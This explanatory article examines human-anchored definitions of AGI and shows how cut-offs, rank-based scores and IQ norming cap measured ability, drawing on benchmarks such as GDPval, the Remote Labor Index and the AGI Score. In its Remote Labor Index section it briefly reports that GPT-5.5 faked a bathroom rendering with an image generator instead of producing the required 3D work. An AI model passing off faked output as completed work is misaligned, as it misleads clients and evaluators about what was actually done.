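# Definitions of AGI that stop at human level, and how to measure what lies beyond

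## How a definition of AGI is tied to human ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities, unlike one that only plays Go or only predicts protein shapes. Definitions differ on how broad and how good those abilities must be, but most use human ability as the standard. *AGI* (METR, 2025), a short overview from a group that evaluates AI systems, gives the common meaning as a system at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system well above human level across nearly all domains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts AGI at roughly the level of the median person, and ASI above anything a large, well-coordinated group of human experts could do.

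The definition matters more now that companies say they have met it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). One expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* did not accept the claim, saying that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it against.

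Part of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating generality with level of intelligence. These are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. In the same article, Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into use, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He and the other pioneers fully expected machines to pass it.

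### The human comparison in early definitions

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each destabilize a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Under Gubrud's definition, an advanced artificial general intelligence must "rival or surpass the human brain" in speed and complexity, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included organizing a mine and planning a battle. The system does not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

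Gubrud's definition uses the human brain to set the level of ability a machine must reach, and the work people do to set the range of tasks it must handle. But the words "or surpass" mean there is no upper limit, and Gubrud did not expect machines to stop at human level. He argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because a machine does not tire, has direct access to fast calculation and databases, and can be copied without 20 years of schooling. He also thought AI would probably develop unevenly and bypass human equivalence altogether.

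According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001 for a book of Goertzel's, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg co-authored the 2026 paper, so this is partly a participant's account. The book's definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve a variety of complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. A definition that made no comparison with people was therefore available early on, though it does not specify how much of each ability is enough.

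The definition of AGI that spread compares machines with people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine prominent definitions and describes the one Legg and Goertzel popularized as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's 2018 charter also compares AGI with people, but bases the comparison on work, describing systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

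### The four parts of a human-anchored definition

A human-anchored definition takes its threshold or its scale from what people can do. Morris and colleagues noticed that the typical wording leaves two questions unanswered: what tasks, and which people? Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds the conditions of access and effort under which the people and the machine work. To get from there to a number or a verdict, someone also has to decide how to compare results and how to add them up. So a human-anchored definition has four parts:

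- a task list
- a reference group, meaning the people with whom the definition compares the AI system
- a rule for comparing one result with the human baseline, which is the measured human performance on that task
- a rule for combining the results into a score or a verdict

Small changes to a definition's list of tasks can change what counts as AGI. Gubrud's definition refers to "industrial or military operations". Burnell and colleagues quote it without the words "industrial or military", which broadens it to operations of any kind. Their own list consists of ten mental faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten categories, but takes them from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built on a century of test results. Both lists leave out economic value. Most definitions also leave out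 physical tasks such as carrying a box, so a system that can't do them could still qualify as AGI.

The same system may or may not count as AGI, depending on which people it is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues are stricter and count only adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Many adults know no English, so an essay better than most adults in the world could write may still be ordinary among fluent writers.

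The same group of people can perform at different levels. Burnell and colleagues want the human volunteers to work under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Genewein and colleagues point out that the human threshold also rises over time, because people can do more with better technology and textbooks. They therefore tie AGI to the median individual of today.

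The comparison rule defines how to measure the machine's result against people's. The measure can be whether the machine reached the baseline, what multiple of the baseline it achieved, or how many people it beat.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how a definition combines results across abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten domains a weight of 10% and add the scores, so a system with no ability in one domain could still score 90%. Morris and colleagues require a given level on "most" cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to keep their ten results separate as a profile, and treat a result below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, so a system that scores 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule could be clearly deficient under theirs.

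Aguilera Briones tested how much such choices matter, using the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, one supported the claim, three did not, and the economic family yielded no verdict because evidence about replaced labor was lacking. The verdicts differed even though the evidence about the systems was the same in all five cases. The tally is only a demonstration, since a single author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

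### Where a cap can enter

A cap is the highest value that a measure's design allows. In a human-anchored definition, the cap usually comes from the comparison rule, which can introduce it in three places.

A pass mark is the coarsest way to tie a definition of AGI to human ability. A system either reaches the human baseline on a task or does not, and passing by a wide margin counts the same as passing by a narrow one. Counting the passes gives coverage, the share of a fixed list of human tasks or abilities on which the system reaches the baseline. Because coverage is a share of a fixed list, it cannot exceed 100%.

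The ratio of a system's performance to human performance shows how far the system is below or above human level. If people solve 20 problems in an hour and a system solves 10, the ratio is 0.5; if the system solves 60, it is 3. The ratio can keep rising unless the designers of the measure cap it at 1, which makes solving 60 problems count the same as solving 20.

A score based on rank among people has a cap without anyone having to set one. Burnell and colleagues propose to score a system by the percentage of the human sample that it outperforms. Once it outperforms everyone, its score is 100 percent and cannot rise further. Measurement near the top is also difficult because the best result in a sample depends on who took part, and Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range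 of human ability.

A measure is saturated when systems score at or near its cap and it no longer separates them. A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a test of whether AI can solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on it, against 48% for the average human tester, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Nvidia had already reached 100% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by adding elaborate memory and tools; without them, that model scored roughly 30%. The tenth-of-a-point gap between Astra and Nvidia's setup doesn't show which is better at unfamiliar problems, or by how much. OpenAI's Brockman declared the test saturated on the day of Astra's release.

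### The general formula

A score that uses ratios with a cut-off has this form:

S = Σ wᵢ × min(1, aᵢ/hᵢ), where Σ wᵢ = 1

For each task i on the list, aᵢ is the AI system's result and hᵢ is the human baseline, which is in the same unit and greater than zero. The cut-off is min(1, aᵢ/hᵢ), the smaller of 1 and the ratio. The weight wᵢ is how much the task counts. Σ is the sum over all tasks, and S is the score, usually written as a percentage.

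The formula contains all four parts of the definition. The task list sets the range of i, the reference group sets each hᵢ, the min is the comparison rule, and the weighted sum is the combining rule.

S cannot exceed 1, because no term min(1, aᵢ/hᵢ) exceeds 1 and the weights add up to 1. It equals 1 exactly when the system reaches or exceeds the human baseline on every task with nonzero weight. Improvement on such a task raises S in proportion until the system reaches the baseline, after which further improvement adds nothing.

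The other two comparison rules can be written the same way. A pass mark replaces the min with 1 if aᵢ is at least hᵢ and with 0 otherwise. A rank replaces it with the fraction of the reference group whose results are below aᵢ. Each replacement still has a largest value of 1, so the argument about the sum still holds.

The formula needs results that can keep rising, such as problems solved per hour. If people already score 90 out of 100 on a test, the ratio can never exceed about 1.11, even if it isn't capped. When a lower result is better, as with the time taken to complete a task, the ratio must be inverted.

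### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a test has five tasks, each with a weight of one fifth. System A does as well as people on all five. System B does as well as people on two and ten times as well on the other three. With the cut-off, each tenfold ratio counts as 1, so both systems score 100%. Without it, A still scores 100%, while B scores (1 + 1 + 10 + 10 + 10)/5 = 6.4, or 640%.

The cut-off is not simply a mistake. Another system, C, is 32 times better than people at one task and cannot do the other four at all.

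| System | Results as multiples of the human baseline | Score with the cut-off | Score without the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1, 1, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | 640% |
| C | 32, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20% | 640% |

Without the cut-off, C ties with B and beats A, although C is about as far from general as a system can be. With the cut-off, C drops to 20% because one very high score can no longer make up for four failures, but A and B become indistinguishable.

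Something similar has happened with real systems. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) scored game-playing agents on 57 Atari games with the same kind of formula, which also subtracts the score of random play and never goes below zero. With the cut-off at human level, their agent averaged 100% and a rival, MuZero, averaged about 90%. Without the cut-off, MuZero led, averaging about 5,662% to Agent57's 4,766% or so.

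Ranking systems against a reference group of people would distinguish A from B. If the baseline is the median person, A ranks in the middle of the human range on every task, and B ranks higher on three. But if B's score on those three tasks, ten times the median, is already higher than anyone in the reference group can achieve, a system that scores a hundred times the median on them would get the same rank as B.

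A measure's cap is the highest score that its scoring rule allows, so a full score is not evidence that the intelligence of AI systems has a limit.

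## Definitions by share of human work

Some definitions of AGI are based on how much of people's paid work a machine could do. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone measuring a system against this definition must first decide what almost every word in it means.

### The wording of OpenAI's charter

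"Most" means more than half, but the charter doesn't specify whether that is half of tasks, jobs, hours or wages, and these measures can give different answers. Suppose low-paid jobs account for 60% of an economy's working hours and 35% of its wages. A system that can do all of those jobs and no others can do most of the work measured by hours, but only 35% of it measured by wages.

"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. A system that drafts a slightly worse contract than a lawyer would, but does it in a minute for a dollar, outperforms the lawyer only on speed and cost. The charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers, specialists or the best person in each field. The definition METR uses settles some of this by requiring that the AI be able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even complex projects lasting months.

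"Economically valuable" presumably means that somebody would pay for the work, so the definition depends on prices, which change. "Work" includes physical work, so software that could do every office job might still fall short. The plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether one system must do all this or several specialized ones could qualify together.

"Outperform" sets a threshold for each kind of work, and "most" sets a second threshold for the share of work at which a system outperforms people. The definition doesn't measure how far a system exceeds either threshold, so a system slightly better than people at 51% of work meets it, and so does one a thousand times better at all of it.

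A threshold may be enough for OpenAI's purposes. Its charter lists commitments, including one to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. That promise needs a point at which it takes effect, and progress beyond that point doesn't change what OpenAI has promised to do.

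### Nilsson's employment test and the survey milestones

The idea of measuring AI by the jobs it can do is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founding AI researcher, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". His proposal, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer.

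Nilsson's test is easier to meet than OpenAI's definition in that machines must do jobs "acceptably" rather than "outperform" humans, but harder in that a machine has to do the whole job, including any cleaning. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the test as more demanding than having a robot earn a university degree. Nilsson later loosened it, so that machines needed only the potential to automate the jobs. This makes sense for a test of ability, since people may keep a job for legal or social reasons long after a machine could do it. The fraction of jobs also shows partial progress, which OpenAI's yes-or-no definition does not. But it stops at 100%, when machines can do every job on the list acceptably.

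Forecasting surveys use the end of that scale as a milestone. In late 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the task milestone by 2047 and of the occupation milestone by 2116.

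That 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Both questions were about feasibility, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap. The forecasts are outdated, given how far AI has advanced since 2023, but the gap still suggests that researchers picture something different when they hear "all occupations" than when they hear "all tasks".

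### GDPval

OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval*, is the closest to its definition. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it to compare AI models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those with at least 60% digital tasks. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

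Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The average task takes an expert seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from a subset of 220, with five tasks for each occupation.

To score a model, other experts from the same occupation rank its product and the human one, both unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

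Because ties count, the score measures how often AI work is at least as good as an expert's, a weaker condition than outperforming the expert. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money the models could save, but kept those estimates separate from the score. If two models each produce a report as good as the expert's, both get a tie, even if one is a hundred times faster.

GDPval reaches its maximum score when graders never prefer the human product. Scores may level off before that, because human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. GPT-5.5 lost 15% of its comparisons, and some of those losses may therefore reflect the graders' tastes more than the model's mistakes.

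Patwardhan and colleagues nevertheless list "no upper limit" among the benchmark's advantages, reasoning that testers can replace the human products with those of stronger and stronger models and keep comparing. That would work, but the score would then show how often one AI beats another rather than a share of human work.

The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) already leaves out any percentage against human experts. It uses a version of GDPval from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which compares models with each other and converts the outcomes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes a DeepSeek model's rating at 1,600, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866. On the usual Elo scale, this means Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would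 beat a professional. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include no version of GDPval.

### The Remote Labor Index

*GDPval*'s tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It used 240 projects, collected mostly through the freelancing platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some cost more than $10,000.

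Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and give it one of three grades:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

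Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. The evaluators record when the AI has done better than the professional, but the automation rate doesn't show this.

At the benchmark's release in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was first on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra was second with 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

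The July update also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. After some tuning, the judge matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, which a judge can catch only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

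The Remote Labor Index also shows that measuring "most work" and "most of the value of work" can give different results on the same data. Mazeika and colleagues added up what the professionals had charged for the projects each agent completed. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. At such low scores a single project can change the dollar figure a lot, so these gaps are weak evidence about the models.

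The automation rate is still far below 100%. Even a rate of 100% would mean only that clients would accept the AI's work on every project in the benchmark. The benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues note that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at such work. They also compute an Elo rating, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. This rating can exceed the human level because evaluators choose the better result when two agents both complete a project.

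### One model, two answers

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but did acceptable work on only 6.25% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. It therefore does either most economically valuable work at expert level or very little of it, depending on which test is used to represent that work.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own Remote Labor Index has far more design, audio and video work, which requires an agent to operate specialized software and check the result by eye or ear. Neither is a fair sample of the economy. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which its creators calculated wages, the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and both leave out physical work.

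Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not imply that AI can do digital jobs from end to end, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained. In a whole job, someone also has to work out what the task is, and models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

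### The list of valuable work moves

The work that makes up an economy changes over time, whereas a benchmark's task list can stay fixed. *AGI Defined*, an item in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, argues that the internal combustion engine would have met OpenAI's definition in the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of work worldwide.

The example isn't quite fair, since an engine is not a "highly autonomous" system and a tractor needed a driver. But a self-driving tractor would raise the same problem. A machine that only farmed could have outperformed people at most of the valuable work of 1900, but it would outperform them at only a small part of today's, because food production is now a much smaller share of paid work.

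Automation itself can cause this shift. Suppose an economy spends $100 on work, including $40 on one task. A machine takes over that task, and the task's price falls by 90%. If people buy the same amount of everything as before, they now spend $4 on the task and $60 on the rest. The task's share of value has dropped from 40% to 4/64, or about 6%, even though the machine's abilities have not changed.

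This can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system outperforms people at that task and at others worth $15. Before the price fell, it covered 55% of the value of work, which is "most". Afterwards it covers $19 out of $64, or about 30%, so it no longer qualifies as AGI, even though the price fell because the system was so good at the task.

The result depends on how much more of the task people buy once it is cheap:

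| Amount bought after the price falls | Spending on the task | Spending on everything else | Task's share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | $4 | $60 | 6% |
| 10 times as much | $40 | $60 | 40% |
| 20 times as much | $80 | $60 | 57% |

The machine in the last row can do only one task, yet it accounts for most of the economy's valuable work, so it would satisfy the "most" in OpenAI's definition.

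Fixing the list and its prices at a chosen date would stop the score from moving by itself. Mazeika and colleagues do this with a measure they call autoflation, which is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing their fixed set of projects:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (cost using only people)

Autoflation rises as the AI gets cheaper, so unlike the automation rate, it measures part of the margin. But it can't exceed 100%, because the cost can't fall below zero. If an AI does a $200 project for $2, the saving is 99%. If a later model does it for two cents, a hundredth of the cost, the saving rises only to 99.99%.

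A fixed list also goes out of date as people take up new kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of people who did arithmetic for a living. The electronic calculator took over their jobs but could do none of the work in the jobs they moved to. They argue that AI is likely to be different, because a system able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appear. If they are right, changes to the list matter less for a general system than for current systems, which do some kinds of work far better than others.

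### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and had rights to its technology, but according to the newsletter *AGI Defined*, OpenAI could withhold any model that attained AGI. In the newsletter's view, a clear taxonomy of AGI would make it harder for either company to change the criteria to suit itself.

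OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as generating $100 billion in profits, according to a December 2024 press report that METR cites. This threshold is much easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit is a poor guide to ability. If two companies had equally capable systems, competition could push prices down until neither made much money. A company with a weaker system and no rivals might pass $100 billion.

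The definition has since lost most of its contractual force. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, including models built after AGI. In April 2026 they revised the deal again so that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft run until 2030 regardless of technological progress, which means declaring AGI no longer ends them.

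In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles that emphasized AGI less than the 2018 charter did, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman called the release of Astra the beginning of the "AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, a research society that runs a conference and journal on AGI, pointed out in its reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

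The society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including Nilsson's. It found evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, but no direct results for Astra on others. It also noted that the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 99.9%, warns against treating a saturated score as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, answered Huang with a more specific standard. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten very different tasks, and would consider success on at least eight to be strong evidence of generality.

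OpenAI's charter also provides a standard for judging Brockman's claim, and the evidence is mixed. Astra's 20.83% on the Remote Labor Index is well short of "most". The older GPT-5.5 had already passed 80% on GDPval, but that test counts ties and leaves out much of what people do at work.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then helped formalize and check it. The AGI Society cautioned that Astra can't necessarily do everything that several AI systems can do. The charter's definition doesn't make that distinction, because it refers to "systems" in the plural.

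## Percentage scores on human cognitive tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the mental abilities people use at work. These abilities change slowly, while the value of a kind of work can collapse within a few years. To qualify, a system must at least equal a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Each system gets an AGI Score from 0% to 100%, and one that reaches 100% is AGI.

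### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. The model is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at number puzzles are usually good at shape puzzles too, but only slightly better than average at remembering names, both kinds of puzzle probably depend on one ability and remembering names on another.

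The model has three levels. The top level is general intelligence, or g, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom level contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as memory span. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a version by Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and muscles.

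They also split one ability on McGrew's list, long-term storage and retrieval, into two domains and merged two others, processing speed and reaction time, into one. They weighted the resulting ten domains equally, both to reward breadth and because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI. But how much each ability counts still depends on the grouping. If long-term memory were one domain out of nine, GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57%.

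Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree, however much people depend on it. Tests based on the CHC model might therefore not reveal that an AI lacks such an ability.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is worth up to 10%.

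| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
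| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in one minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Different versions of the paper give GPT-5's total as 57% or 58%. The extra point comes from working memory, which the summary table in the 58% version lists as 5%. But GPT-5's scores on the four parts of that domain are 2%, 0%, 1% and 1%, which add up to 4%, so the correct total is 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues' website also gives 57%.

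GPT-5's lowest score is in long-term memory storage. In one test, the system sees several faces with names and has to match them again after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, in a new session so that it can't look back at the earlier conversation. Developers often compensate for this weakness by giving a model a very long text to work from, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make AI look more general than it is.

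These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the original paper's figures. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected mostly ordinary research and engineering to close the remaining gaps. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, put the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Later models made Khoja more confident in that forecast.

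### From a puzzle to a percentage

On-the-spot reasoning shows how a system's answers become points. The largest part of this domain is induction, or finding a rule from examples, which is worth 4%. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker picks the missing figure in a patterned grid. The scoring has four steps:

1. The system solves two private sets of puzzles.
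2. The evaluators work out what percentage of people it beats on each set and average the two percentages.
3. The system earns nothing if the average is below 50, 1% if it is at least 50 but below 90, and 2% if it is 90 or higher.
4. The system does this once with images and once with descriptions in words, which makes 4% the maximum.

GPT-5 earned 2% for induction and full marks for deduction (2%), working out what other people know or believe (2%) and planning (1%). It failed the last part, a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning and a system must make fewer than 15 errors to earn 1%. Its total for the domain was 7%.

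A system that beats 91% of people on both versions of the Raven's puzzles earns 4% for induction, and so does one that beats everybody. The third step discards the difference between them before the domain scores are added up, so changing the domain weights can't recover it. Deduction is scored the same way. A system needs 86% on a set of logic questions, which is roughly human level, and gains nothing by getting 100%.

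The scoring rules differ by ability, but every score has a maximum. In science, a system earns 1% if it is proficient in one of three subjects and 2% if it is proficient in two. Proficiency in the third adds nothing, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for a fair amount of scientific knowledge, not knowledge of every subject. For speed, a system earns 1% for each of ten simple tasks on which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. If that adult copies 40 words in a minute, a system that copies 40 gets the same 1% as one that copies 40,000.

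GPT-5 reached the maximum score in mathematics in 2025. The hardest mathematics problems in the test come from school competitions and undergraduate courses. The OpenAI model that generated the Navier–Stokes proof therefore couldn't score higher than GPT-5 in mathematics, so a system can be far above human level in one domain long before its total score reaches 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not set out to measure that range. They say their definition describes the abilities individuals often have, not the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. They define superintelligence separately, as an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and give no score for it.

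Even so, 100% is a high standard for a person. It requires mastery of everything on the list, which goes well beyond a college degree. The list also includes generating short videos, which few people could do without tools. "Well-educated adult" therefore describes the standard only loosely. For some abilities, such as speed, the standard is the average well-educated adult, and for others it is someone in the top tenth of the population.

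The definition specifies tasks rather than one fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can choose the best tests available at the time. They also have to check that a system hasn't memorized the answers. Because both steps require judgment, two careful evaluators could give the same system different scores.

### Why intelligence tests run out at the top

Removing the cut-offs from the AGI Score wouldn't help much, because intelligence tests have ceilings of their own. A publisher first gives a new test to a sample of people, often a few thousand, who represent the population. This is called norming. The publisher then converts each number of correct answers into a position in that sample, and the position into an IQ:

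IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely people's results spread, and it equals 15 IQ points in this formula. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and does better than about 98% of people.

Test publishers choose questions that help rank people. They usually drop a question if everyone in the sample answers it correctly or nobody does, because it doesn't affect the ranking. The hardest questions left are therefore ones that at least some people in the sample could answer.

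Suppose a test has 60 questions, and people answer 40 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 6. A perfect score is 20/6, or about 3.3, standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 150. A system that can barely answer all 60 questions gets the same score as one that could answer much harder ones. The test can't measure an IQ of 200, because that would require 80 correct answers.

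Sample size also matters. In a sample of 2,000 people, the top scorer's rank corresponds to an IQ of about 149. To give anyone a higher score, the publisher has to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve beyond the people it tested. Harder questions would raise the test's ceiling, but if nobody in the sample can answer them, there are no human results to convert into an IQ.

### What an "AI IQ of 200" could mean

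On a bell curve, an IQ of 200 is about 6.7 standard deviations above the average, which only one person in 76 billion would reach. The highest scorer among today's 8.3 billion people would have an IQ of about 195. If IQ is a rank, a system that beats every living person has an IQ of at least 195, and there is no way to tell whether 200, 300 or 3,000 would be more accurate.

Someone could instead measure distance in IQ, and keep counting standard deviations past the best person. This scale has no upper limit, but it produces strange results. Suppose people repeat an average of 7 digits from memory, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A simple program that stores and repeats 1,000 digits would have an IQ of about 10,000 on that test. The number is so large partly because people differ so little in how many digits they can repeat.

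An IQ of 200 could not mean that a system is twice as intelligent as an average person. IQ has no true zero, so its ratios have no meaning. (Some famous IQs near 200 come from an older formula for children, which divided mental age by actual age. An AI has neither.)

It also wouldn't mean that the system is good at everything brilliant people are good at. Psychologists can infer a lot from one reasoning test because people's abilities tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, so they don't treat the Raven's puzzles as a measure of a system's overall intelligence. Their own results support the warning: GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage, a combination that in a person would indicate a neurological disorder.

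A test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. Aguilera Briones points out that standardizing a test on people makes the procedure repeatable, but doesn't establish that the questions measure the same property in an AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a comparison by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires and then by their behavior on matching tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The study is about attitudes more than intelligence, so it doesn't show that reasoning tests fail in the same way, but it is a good reason to check that they work on AI.

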